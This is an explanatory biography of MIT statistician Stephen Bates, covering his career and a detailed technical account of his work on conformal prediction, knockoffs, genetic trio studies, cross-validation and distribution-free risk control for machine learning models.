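# Stephen Bates: career and research from Stanford statistics to MIT EECS

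## Career, honors and the statistical ideas behind the work

Stephen Bates is a statistician and an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He develops methods for measuring how often an AI model errs, keeping those errors below a chosen level, and drawing sound scientific conclusions from data that AI models help to produce. Many of these methods are distribution-free, meaning their guarantees hold whatever probability distribution produced the data.

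A model that labels photographs shows why such methods are needed. A neural network typically assigns a number to every possible label. The numbers add up to one, so they look like probabilities, but training does not guarantee that they are accurate. A network can frequently assign 0.99 to a wrong label. Someone who wants to use it in a hospital or a laboratory needs a statement about its errors that holds even when these numbers are inaccurate.

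Bates came to this problem from classical statistics. His earliest papers are about hypothesis tests and genetics, and machine learning became the main subject of his papers only after his doctorate.

### Education and appointments

Bates studied statistics and mathematics at Harvard University, where he received a BS, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *New Faculty (2023-2024)*. He also taught mathematics for a year at NYU Shanghai. In *About me*, Bates says he did both before his doctorate but doesn't give dates.

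Bates's Stanford years are better documented, because the university library catalogs its dissertations. Bates completed a PhD in Stanford's Department of Statistics under the statistician and mathematician Emmanuel Candès, with the dissertation *Conditional independence testing for variable selection and causal inference* (2020). The statisticians Robert Tibshirani and Stefan Wager served on the committee. The dissertation deals with tests of whether one variable still carries information about an outcome once the other variables are known, and its applications include human genetics.

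After Stanford, Bates was a postdoctoral researcher in the statistics and EECS departments at the University of California, Berkeley. He names one person he worked with there, Michael I. Jordan, whose research spans statistics and machine learning. His time at Berkeley fell between his 2020 degree and his 2023 appointment at MIT. *Stephen Bates*, a biography from the science outreach organization Wonderfest, which made him a "Science Envoy" in 2021, places him at Berkeley that year. By then he was working on the uncertainty of complex machine learning algorithms.

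He joined MIT EECS as an assistant professor in September 2023, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Stephen Bates*, and belongs to the department's faculty in artificial intelligence and decision-making. MIT LIDS, the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, lists him among its faculty and principal investigators. He is also a principal investigator at the Jameel Clinic, MIT's center for AI in health, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stephen Bates*. He was still at MIT in 2026, when he was scheduled to speak at the Joint Statistical Meetings on 3 August about distribution-free methods for data on how long it takes for an event to happen, according to his entry in the program, American Statistical Association's *Stephen Bates*.

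Bates is X-Window Consortium Professor at MIT, according to MIT EECS's *Stephen Bates* and the faculty list in MIT's *Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science*. The list gives the same title to two of his colleagues, Gabriele Farina and Tess Smidt, and other sources support this. Farina says in *Gabriele Farina* that he holds the X-Window Consortium Career Development Chair, and MIT EECS's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships* announced Smidt's appointment to it, effective 1 July 2021. Most likely, the endowment now supports several professors at once.

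The X Consortium, which coordinated development of the X Window System for computer displays, set up Bates's chair to promote academic interest in human-computer interfaces. It was called the X-Consortium Professorship when the computer scientist Seth Teller became its second holder, according to MIT News. Bates does not work on interfaces, and the later label "career development" suggests that the chair supports faculty early in their careers. MIT has published a starting date for Smidt but not for Bates, who cannot have held the chair before he arrived in September 2023.

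### Collaborators

Bates lists 38 papers from 2019 to 2024 in *Publications and preprints*. Jordan coauthored 19 of them and Candès coauthored seven. Six of those seven date from Bates's Stanford years or grew out of subjects he worked on there. Jordan also coauthored the seventh, *Learn then Test*.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, a machine learning researcher, shares 16 of the 38 papers with Bates. The first is *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2021. The shared papers also include most of the work on guarantees for predictions: *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, *Learn then Test* and *Conformal Risk Control*. These papers move from sets of possible answers to limits on other kinds of error. Angelopoulos is also the first author of *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which appeared in *Science*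 in 2023 and concerns scientific estimates that rely partly on a model's predictions. The two also wrote a tutorial for newcomers, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2022), which goes from a few lines of Python code to the proofs.

The statistician Lihua Lei coauthored four papers with Bates. Three are the papers on error control just named, which Angelopoulos also coauthored. Bates and Lei wrote the fourth, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, with Candès, Yaniv Romano and Matteo Sesia. That paper connects the two halves of Bates's career by using a tool made for predictions to test hypotheses.

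Jitendra Malik, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, also has four papers with Bates, all coauthored by Angelopoulos and Jordan. All four concern images or methods that the group tested on images. One is a 2024 preprint on using AI to sort medical scans.

Romano has written eight of the listed papers with Bates, twice as many as Lei or Malik. Romano and Bates have continued to publish together after the period the list covers. The *Bates, Stephen* page of ML Anthology, which indexes papers from machine learning venues, includes a 2026 paper by Shai Feldman, Bates and Romano on conformal prediction when some labels are corrupted.

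### Honors

Stanford's statistics department gave Bates its Theodore W. Anderson Theory of Statistics Dissertation Award, which recognizes theoretical work by the department's own graduates. His dissertation also contained a good deal of applied genetics. The department gives other dissertation awards each year for applied statistics, interdisciplinary research and probability theory. According to the department's *2026 Department Dissertation Awards* (2026), each award carried $1,000 that year, and the Anderson award went to Ran Xie for work on estimating how many variables vary together in complex models.

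Bates also reports that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a general science journal, chose his 2020 paper with Sesia, Chiara Sabatti and Candès as a cover article and invited a commentary on it. The paper is about finding causes of traits in the genes of parents and their children. Editors choose the cover article, and it carries no prize. The invited commentary is arguably more significant, because it means the editors wanted another researcher to explain the paper to readers outside its field.

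The third honor is the Alexey Chervonenkis Best Paper Award of the Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications (COPA), a specialist meeting on the family of methods described in the rest of this section. It went to *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos, Karl Krauth, Bates, Yixin Wang and Jordan. The award is for one paper in a small field, chosen by the people best placed to check its mathematics.

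### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a prediction set, which contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues invented the method, and Angelopoulos and Bates credit its central theorem to Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders. Bates and his coauthors have extended the method to other kinds of error and data, and explained it to people who build AI systems.

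The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and a calibration set of labeled examples that were not used in training. The number of these examples is n, and α is the share of misses the user will accept. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, so α = 0.1 means 90% coverage. The procedure then has three steps.

1. Give every calibration example a score that is high when the model's output fits the true answer badly. For a classifier, the simplest score is one minus the number that the model assigned to the true label.
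2. Sort the scores and find the cutoff. It is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
3. For a new case, score each possible answer as if it were the true one, and include every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 1,000 calibration photographs and a target of 90%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901, so the cutoff is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label to which the model gives at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. For a sharp photograph of a fox squirrel, the model might give "fox squirrel" 0.93, and the set then holds only that label. For a blurred one, it might give 0.48 to "fox squirrel", 0.27 to "gray fox" and 0.16 to "marmot", and the set then holds all three. The set grows when the model is unsure, so its size gives the user an indication of the model's uncertainty.

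The reason for 901 instead of 900 lies in the proof, which is short. Put the score of the new photograph's true label together with the 1,000 calibration scores. If the new photograph is the same kind of draw as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 places in the ranking (leaving ties aside). The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that score falls in one of the lowest 901 places, and the chance of this is 901/1,001, or about 90.01%. With the 900th score as the cutoff the chance would be 900/1,001, about 89.91%, just short of the target. In general, again without ties, the guarantee reads

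1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit protects the user from too many misses, and the upper limit rules out the trivial solution of listing every label every time, at least when n is large. With very few examples, only the trivial solution is possible. For 90% coverage with eight calibration examples, k is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to include every label.

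The argument uses an assumption about the data in only one step, the claim that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. That claim follows from exchangeability, which means the data were equally likely to arrive in any order. Angelopoulos and Bates state their theorem under the stronger condition that the data are independent draws from a single distribution. Exchangeability doesn't restrict the shape of the distribution or the model, so the method works even on a neural network that nobody fully understands. But the assumption can fail in ordinary situations. If the calibration photographs come from one camera and the new ones from another that blurs everything, the new scores will tend to be high, more than 10% of them may land above the cutoff, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Statisticians call this kind of difference between the calibration data and later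 data distribution shift.

A bad model does not break the guarantee, but it makes the sets larger and less informative. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, the procedure would return a random selection of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time but useless. The calibration step makes the sets valid, but their usefulness depends on the score, so most of the practical skill goes into choosing it.

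The same three steps work when the answer is a number. Suppose a model estimates a lower and an upper limit for tomorrow's temperature, meant to enclose the true value nine times in ten. Each calibration day's score is how far the true temperature fell outside the limits, and it is negative if the temperature fell between them. The user then widens the interval by the cutoff at each end. If the model's intervals were too wide, the cutoff is negative and the interval shrinks.

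The 90% is an average over cases, not a guarantee for any one case or kind of case. If nine photographs in ten are easy and their sets always contain the true label, while one in ten is hard and its set always misses, coverage is exactly 90% even though the method fails on every hard photograph. Real failures are milder, but the simple score above, which gives the smallest sets on average, still tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this imbalance by using a different score, which adds the model's number for the true label to its numbers for all the labels ranked above it, but their formal guarantee is still an average.

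The average is also taken over random calibration samples. Two users who each collect 1,000 examples from the same source will get slightly different cutoffs, and each cutoff covers a fixed share of future cases that need not be 90%. For independent draws without ties, that share has a standard deviation of about one percentage point at this sample size. One user may get 89% coverage and the other 91%, and neither can tell which from the cutoff alone.

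## Hypothesis testing with Stanford colleagues

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that nothing unusual is happening, such as that a gene has no effect on a disease or that a card payment is ordinary. The test turns the data into a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be small when the null hypothesis is false. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. A researcher who uses the threshold 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the null hypothesis is true.

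A 5% error rate is too high when researchers run thousands of tests. If 100 genes out of 10,000 matter, testing the other 9,900 at that rate can produce 495 false findings, far more than the real ones. Researchers usually instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

### Knockoffs as negative controls

In 2015, Rina Foygel Barber and Candès proposed a method for finding which of many variables help determine an outcome, such as which of thousands of genes measured in tumors help determine how severe a tumor is. The researcher creates an artificial copy of each variable, called a knockoff, without looking at the outcome. Any algorithm can then score the importance of the originals and copies together. A gene that doesn't matter is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of copies that outscore their genes by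 some margin gives an estimate of how many irrelevant genes outscore their copies by that margin. If 50 genes outscore their copies by that margin and four copies outscore their genes by it, the estimated share of irrelevant genes among the 50 is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%. The method picks the smallest margin that keeps this estimate within the target and reports the genes that outscore their copies by at least that much.

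The argument works only if swapping any variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged. In the later "model-X" version, the researcher has to know the distribution of the explanatory variables but assumes nothing about how they affect the outcome. Exact duplicates would meet the swapping condition, but every contest would then be a tie, so useful knockoffs have to differ from the originals. A general recipe for making them existed, but statisticians could carry it out only in special cases such as normal distributions and simple chains of variables.

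In *Metropolized Knockoff Sampling* (2019), Bates, Candès and colleagues supplied a sampler for a much larger class of distributions. It takes the variables one at a time, proposes a value for each knockoff, and accepts the proposal with a probability chosen to keep the original and the knockoff interchangeable. If it rejects the proposal, it sets the knockoff equal to the original. The acceptance rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm for sampling from complicated distributions. The algorithm needs only the relative probabilities of different values.

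The difficulty is computing time. Each acceptance probability depends on how the earlier knockoffs arose, so the calculation for one variable repeats the previous variable's calculation twice, and the work doubles with every step. Graphical models avoid most of this work by describing a distribution as a network in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbors. For p variables, the number of probability evaluations grows in proportion to p × 2^w, where w, the treewidth, measures how interconnected the network is. A chain has a treewidth of 1, so the work grows in proportion to its length. A 10 × 10 grid has a treewidth of 10, which makes p × 2^w about 100,000.

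Bates and colleagues also proved that such structure is necessary. Any procedure that makes valid knockoffs for every distribution, and learns about the distribution only by querying its probabilities, needs at least 2^k − 1 queries, where k is the number of knockoffs that differ from their originals. When k is 30, that is more than a billion queries. The bound applies to exact knockoffs. Other groups were already using deep learning to make approximate ones, but these had no formal guarantee at the time.

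### Families as randomized experiments

Knockoffs are only as reliable as the assumed distribution of the variables, and geneticists understand that distribution unusually well. In his dissertation, Bates treats knockoffs and genetic studies of families as two uses of conditional independence testing.

A genome-wide association study looks for genetic variants associated with a trait. Many of the associations are real but have nothing to do with biology. In *Causal inference in genetic trio studies*, Bates, Sesia and colleagues (2020) imagine a study of cholesterol that includes people of French and German ancestry. If Germans drink more beer and beer raises cholesterol, any variant more common among Germans will be associated with cholesterol, even if it doesn't affect cholesterol. Larger samples don't help, because they make weaker associations of this kind detectable too.

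Data on a child and both parents, called a trio, offer a way around this. Each parent has two versions of every chromosome and passes on one, assembled from long stretches of both. The points where it switches from one version to the other, called recombinations, are random, and J. B. S. Haldane described the process mathematically a century ago. Anyone who knows the parents' chromosomes can therefore calculate the probability of each combination the child could inherit. The statistician Ronald Fisher noticed long ago that this resembles an experiment. In *Discussion on "Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies"*, the Cambridge statistician Qingyuan Zhao (2021) quotes Fisher's 1951 remark that meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, had "beautifully randomised" the genotypes.

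The digital twin test uses this randomness to examine one region of the genome at a time.

1. Measure how well the real children's DNA accounts for the trait, with any statistic or machine learning model.
2. Simulate a twin for each child from the same parents. The twin matches the child outside the region, and Haldane's model generates its DNA inside the region.
3. Compute the same measure with the twins in place of the children, and repeat with new twins K times.
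4. Set p = (1 + the number of twin results at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

If nine of 999 sets of twins do at least as well as the real children, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. When the region has no effect on the trait, the real children are one more draw from the same parents, so their result is equally likely to rank anywhere. Ancestry doesn't change this, because the twins of a German child have the same German parents, and a variant that is merely more common among Germans gives the real children no advantage over their twins. The same reasoning applies to diet, neighborhood, upbringing and the parents' choice of each other, but not to a variant that affects whether people join the study or to radiation that damages a parent's reproductive cells, although Bates and his colleagues expect radiation to matter little. A poor model in step 1 makes the test less likely to find a real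 effect but does not increase false alarms.

An older method, the transmission disequilibrium test, checks whether parents pass a variant to affected children more often than chance predicts. Ancestry doesn't confound this test either, but it is a digital twin test of a whole chromosome, so it can't establish where on the chromosome the cause lies. Bates and colleagues simulated 2,500 children whose parents each had one British and one African parent, with a single causal variant on chromosome 22. The older test reported variants all along the chromosome, even at the strict threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. In a purely British population, it reported only variants near the true one. The digital twin test kept the false discovery rate at its target in the mixed population.

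For real data, the group used 2,565 trios from the Autism Sequencing Consortium. They tested regions of different widths around rs910805, a variant on chromosome 20 that an earlier study of about 45,000 people had linked to autism. The preprint, *Causal Inference in Genetic Trio Studies* (2020), gives these results:

| Width of region (million base pairs) | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.237 |
| 2 | 0.146 |
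| 3 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | 0.0244 |
| Whole chromosome | 0.011 |

Bates and his colleagues conclude that confounding does not explain the association and that a causal variant lies somewhere near rs910805. The evidence is modest, since none of the six p-values falls below 0.0083, the threshold under a strict correction for six tests. That correction is harsh, though, for regions that overlap this much. The trios were also part of the study that had singled out the variant, so the researchers call their analysis a practical demonstration and not an independent replication.

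The test cannot identify the exact variant, because only children with a recombination inside the region provide much information. Without one, the child's DNA on either side of the region almost always determines the DNA inside it, so the twin is identical to the child there. A recombination falls in a given stretch of a million base pairs about 1% of the time. Each child inherits two copies of each chromosome, so 2,565 trios yield only about 50 informative events at that width, and even 100,000 would yield only about 2,000.

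Zhao asked how much power the test loses in exchange for its precision about location. He also asked how much it matters that Haldane's model treats recombinations as independent of one another, when they are actually more evenly spaced than that. Other researchers have since reused the digital twins. *Leveraging family data to design Mendelian Randomization that is provably robust* adapts them to a related problem, using genetic variants to help measure the effect of one trait on another. A separate method, *KnockoffTrio*, applies knockoffs to family data. Its creators used it on 14,200 autism trios, more than five times as many as Bates's group had.

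### Many outlier tests with one calibration set

The digital twin test ranks a real result among simulated ones. When no model like Haldane's is available, real examples can take the place of the simulations. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this approach for problems such as fraud detection. A bank has a collection of ordinary payments and wants to know which new ones don't belong. It trains a model on some of the ordinary payments to score how unusual a payment looks, and keeps the other n as a calibration set. The p-value of a new payment is

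p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration payments look at least as unusual as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. It is valid by the same ranking argument as conformal prediction.

Testing many payments against the same calibration set can cause problems for the bank. If that set happens to contain too few odd-looking payments, every new payment looks more suspicious than it should, and all the p-values are too low together. For scores without ties, the correlation between the p-values of any two ordinary payments is exactly 1/(n + 2), about 0.001 in this example. The effect of this small correlation adds up over many payments. Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that they are independent. With three times as many new payments as calibration payments, the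 shared error doubles the standard deviation of the pooled result. In large samples, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time then does so 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is 71.7% or more.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control the false discovery rate, does not have this problem. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and reports those k cases, where α is the target rate. With 1,000 new payments and a target of 10%, it reports at least 40 payments if the 40th smallest p-value is at most 0.004. Statisticians already knew that the procedure still works under a particular kind of positive dependence, in which a higher p-value for one true null hypothesis makes high p-values more likely for the rest. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have this property.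 Roughly speaking, a shared error makes false alarms cluster in the same batches. Fisher's test adds up the evidence, so such a cluster can push it over its threshold. The false discovery rate is an average of proportions, so a batch with 20 false alarms and no true findings counts the same as a batch with one false alarm and no true findings. If 90% of the new payments are ordinary, the procedure keeps the rate at or below 9% when the target is 10%.

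The size of the calibration set still matters. With 999 calibration payments, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in the example above the procedure must report either no payments or at least ten. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and the bank has only one. With 100 calibration payments, a p-value threshold of 0.1 has a real chance of flagging more than 15% of ordinary payments, while with 1,600 it is very unlikely to flag more than 12%.

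For users who want more certainty, the paper provides adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment raises the p-values, which makes true outliers harder to detect. With 1,000 calibration points, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### Cross-validation and its error bars

Small correlations cause a similar problem in cross-validation, perhaps the most common way to estimate how often a model will be wrong. The usual version splits the data into ten parts, or folds. It trains the model on nine, measures the errors on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing. The estimate is the average of all the errors. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) asked what this number estimates and how reliable the confidence interval around it is. Trevor Hastie,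 like Tibshirani, is a Stanford statistician.

Most users want to know the error of the model they are about to deploy. The paper proves that, for ordinary least squares in a linear model with normal noise of constant variance, cross-validation estimates that error less well than it estimates the average error of models trained on many different data sets of the same size. This follows because the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, while the model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients. In this setting, residuals and coefficients are independent once the features are fixed. A researcher could run cross-validation on a second data set, with the same features but freshly drawn outcomes, and learn just as much about the first model's error.

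The result also covers the bootstrap and a single split into training and test data. It matters less in practice when there are few features and a lot of data, because the two kinds of error are then nearly equal. Outside least squares, the evidence comes from simulations, in which cross-validation tracked the error of the particular model, but only weakly.

The confidence intervals have a more serious flaw. The usual 90% interval is the average error plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, calculated as if the n individual errors were independent. They are not, because every data point used to test one model also helps to train the others. The true variance of the average is

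(1/n) × [a₁ + (m − 1)a₂ + (n − m)a₃],

where m is the number of points in a fold, a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual formula keeps only a₁. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, the usual variance estimate was 2.65 times too small. An average correlation of about 0.02 between errors is enough to cause this. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time and missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

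A better formula can't fully fix this, because Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of its variance. Nested cross-validation avoids this limit by repeating the whole procedure many times on parts of the data, where its answers can be checked.

1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the other nine.
2. Train a model on all nine, and measure its average error on the fold set aside.
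3. Square the difference between the two results. This contains the error of cross-validation plus the noise that comes from testing on a small fold.
4. Estimate that noise from the spread of errors within the fold, and subtract it.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random splits, and average.

The result estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation, which sets the width of the new interval after a small adjustment for sample size. Bates and his colleagues built the interval to cover the deployed model's error because they had no comparable way to measure how accurately cross-validation estimates the average error, even though it estimates the average more precisely. They used 200 random splits in their experiments. The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the deployed model's error. The first row is a close variant of the example above, and the last two use real data.

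| Data | Observations | Features | Usual intervals missed | Nested intervals missed | Width compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two classes | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, two classes | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Simulated, two classes | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, numerical outcome | 50 | 500 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
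| Corn and oat fields | 100 | 174 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

The nested intervals miss at a rate much closer to 10%, but still too often in some of the smallest samples. For the crime data, they are also nearly three times as wide as the usual ones. The method fits about 1,000 times as many models. That took about ten seconds on a personal computer for the 90-observation example, but it would be impractical for a large neural network.

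The usual intervals become accurate as the data grow and the number of features stays fixed, but it is unclear how much data is enough. Even in a plain linear model with ten observations per feature, Bates and colleagues found that these intervals missed about 15% of the time instead of 10%. They left open when the usual intervals, which take less computation, are safe to use. Statisticians are still studying the underlying variance, including in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026).

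## Error guarantees for machine learning predictions

Cross-validation estimates how often a model errs but does not change the model. At Berkeley, Bates turned to adjusting a trained model so that its error stays below a limit the user chooses. His work there with Angelopoulos, Malik and Jordan began with a paper on coverage, *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, which Bates lists as a spotlight presentation at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

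Coverage treats all misses alike, so a set of possible diagnoses that leaves out a stroke counts the same as one that leaves out a harmless finding. It also suits some tasks badly. If a photograph shows ten objects and the model finds nine, a rule that requires every label counts the result as a complete failure. A loss function can distinguish between errors by assigning a number to each kind. In the photograph, the loss could be the share of objects missed, which is 0.1. The risk is the expected loss on new cases.

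Bates and his colleagues developed three methods to keep the risk below a target α. All three take a trained model and tune a setting, λ, on a calibration set. In the photograph example, the model might output every label with a score of at least 1 − λ, so a higher λ adds labels and misses fewer objects.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues started with monotone losses, which never increase as the prediction set grows.

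1. For each λ, compute the average loss on the calibration set.
2. Add a safety margin. For any single λ, the true risk must lie below the resulting bound with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts, often 10%.
3. Choose the smallest λ for which the bound is below α there and at every higher λ.

The true risk at the chosen setting is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration examples.

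Because the risk is monotone in λ, the user can search through many settings without adding a larger margin. Such a search would normally need one, since a risky setting may look safe by luck. Here, all the settings that are too risky lie below the λ at which the true risk is exactly α, and the procedure can choose one of them only if the bound at that λ is wrong. That happens with probability at most δ, however many settings the user tries.

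The group tested the method on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labeled objects. They calibrated on 4,000 photographs, tested on 1,000, and set both the target for missed labels and δ to 10%. They report that the method controlled the risk across 1,000 random splits of the data. Conformal prediction produced larger sets because it had to capture every label in a photograph.

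A second experiment used 1,781 images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 for calibration. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, averaged over the polyps in an image, so missing a small polyp counted as much as missing a large one. The method again met a target of 10%, and the marked areas were about as large as the polyps.

Guarantees are harder to obtain with small calibration sets. With 35 examples, Hoeffding's margin is 0.18, so no setting can meet a risk target of 0.10. When Bates and colleagues had only 35 proteins for calibration, they used an approximation based on the normal distribution. This approximation has no exact guarantee, and it only nearly controlled the risk. As a rough guide, they suggest about 1,000 examples for a target of 0.1 and about 10,000 for a target of 0.001.

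### Learn then Test

Many useful losses are not monotone. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cup, and the loss is the share of reported labels that are false. Reporting "dog" gives a loss of zero. Adding "cat" raises it to a half, and then adding "cup" lowers it to a third.

*Learn then Test* (2022), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, handled such losses with hypothesis tests, the subject of Bates's dissertation. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its risk exceeds α, so a small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe. If the average loss r on n calibration examples is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value exp(−2n(α − r)²), though the paper uses a sharper version.

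A user deploys only one setting, and it could be an unsafe one that passed its test. The method therefore limits the probability that any unsafe setting passes, which is stricter than limiting the false discovery rate. The Bonferroni correction does this by testing each setting at level δ divided by the number of settings. Fixed sequence testing usually loses less statistical power. The user orders the settings in advance, with the most promising first, then tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

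The guarantee covers every setting that passes, so the user can choose among them with the same data, for example by picking the one that finds the most objects. If none passes, the method returns no setting. The method can also control several risks at once by using the largest of their p-values.

One experiment did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model had to reject images unlike its training data while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of ordinary ones. For the images it accepted, its prediction sets could miss the true label at most 1% of the time. The researchers calibrated on 8,000 images and set δ, the permitted failure rate, to 10%. Over 1,000 splits of the data, their sharpest testing procedure broke the limits 10% of the time, the maximum permitted. It also rejected more than 99% of images from ImageNet, a different collection.

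### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, went back to monotone losses and asked for a weaker guarantee, that the risk is at most α on average over calibration sets. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

(n × r + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. In effect, the user adds one imaginary case on which the model does as badly as possible. The real new case can't be worse, so the average over all n + 1 cases stays within α. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected loss is therefore within α too. Monotonicity matters here because the imaginary case can only push λ up, which never increases the loss.

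If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this rule is ordinary conformal prediction. If the cases are independent and the losses are never negative and vary smoothly enough with λ, the average risk is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so it falls only slightly below the allowed level α.

On the polyp images, with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 0.10, the share of missed pixels averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 splits. The theoretical bounds on this average are 0.0980 and 0.10. On MS COCO, with 4,000 calibration photographs and the same target, the share of missed labels averaged 0.0996.

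### The cost of a stronger guarantee

The methods differ in their assumptions and guarantees. In the table, r is again the average calibration loss, and the formulas for the first two methods use the simple Hoeffding bound for losses between 0 and 1.

| | Risk-controlling prediction sets | Learn then Test | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent draws from one distribution | Independent draws from one distribution | Exchangeable |
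| Loss | Monotone | Any loss with a valid p-value | Monotone and bounded |
| Condition on λ | r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) < α, here and at every higher λ | exp(−2n(α − r)²) ≤ δ, with a correction for many tests | (nr + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α |
| Guarantee | Risk at most α with probability 1 − δ | Risk at most α with probability 1 − δ, for all passing settings together | Risk at most α on average |

With 1,000 calibration examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a target of 0.10, conformal risk control allows an average calibration loss r of up to 0.0991, the largest value for which (1,000r + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.10. Risk-controlling prediction sets allow only about 0.066 when δ, the permitted probability of exceeding the target, is 10%, because they subtract Hoeffding's margin of √(2.303/2,000), or 0.034, from the target. Learn then Test has the same limit with fixed sequence testing, but a Bonferroni correction for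 100 settings lowers it to about 0.041.

The stricter limit protects the user from an unlucky calibration set. This is easiest to calculate for a loss that is either 0 or 1, when no two examples have the same score:

| Rule | Highest calibration error accepted | Calibration sets that leave the true risk above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 0.099 | About 48% |
| Exact binomial bound, δ = 10% | 0.087 | About 9% |
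| Simple Hoeffding bound, δ = 10% | 0.066 | About 0.01% |

Conformal risk control leaves the risk slightly above the target nearly half the time and slightly below it otherwise. That may be acceptable for a service that recalibrates every day on new data, since its errors average out. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the model for years has more reason to choose the stronger guarantee, even though it requires larger prediction sets. Hoeffding's inequality makes these sets larger than necessary because it must hold for every possible loss between 0 and 1. With this inequality, a user who asked for a failure rate of 10% got one of about 0.01%. Bates and colleagues present it only as an illustration. They recommend the exact binomial bound for losses of 0 or 1 and, for other bounded losses, a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that adapts to how much the losses vary.

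### Teaching the methods, and a Bayesian criticism

Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial, published in *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* in 2023, gave other researchers standard examples to work from. With Barber, they then wrote a textbook on the proofs, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Papers in applied fields also cite the book, including *SafeImpute* (2026), which is about filling gaps in clinical records.

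In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) reused the tutorial's MS COCO experiment to criticize guarantees that hold only on average over possible calibration sets. They argue that someone who deploys a model has one calibration set and wants to know the risk given that set. They illustrate this with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's example of an astronaut, who cares whether his own spacecraft will last more than how an imaginary fleet would perform on average.

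Their method sorts the n calibration losses, which divide the population of future cases into n + 1 slices. The sizes of these slices are unknown, but their joint distribution is known for independent draws from a continuous distribution. The method simulates many possible sets of sizes, assigns each slice the highest loss it could contain, and adds up the risk. It then picks the smallest λ for which the risk is at most α in 95% of the simulations. Averaging the risk over the simulations instead gives exactly the formula for conformal risk control.

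Snell and Griffiths compared the methods on 10,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration photographs:

| Method | Splits with risk above the target | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
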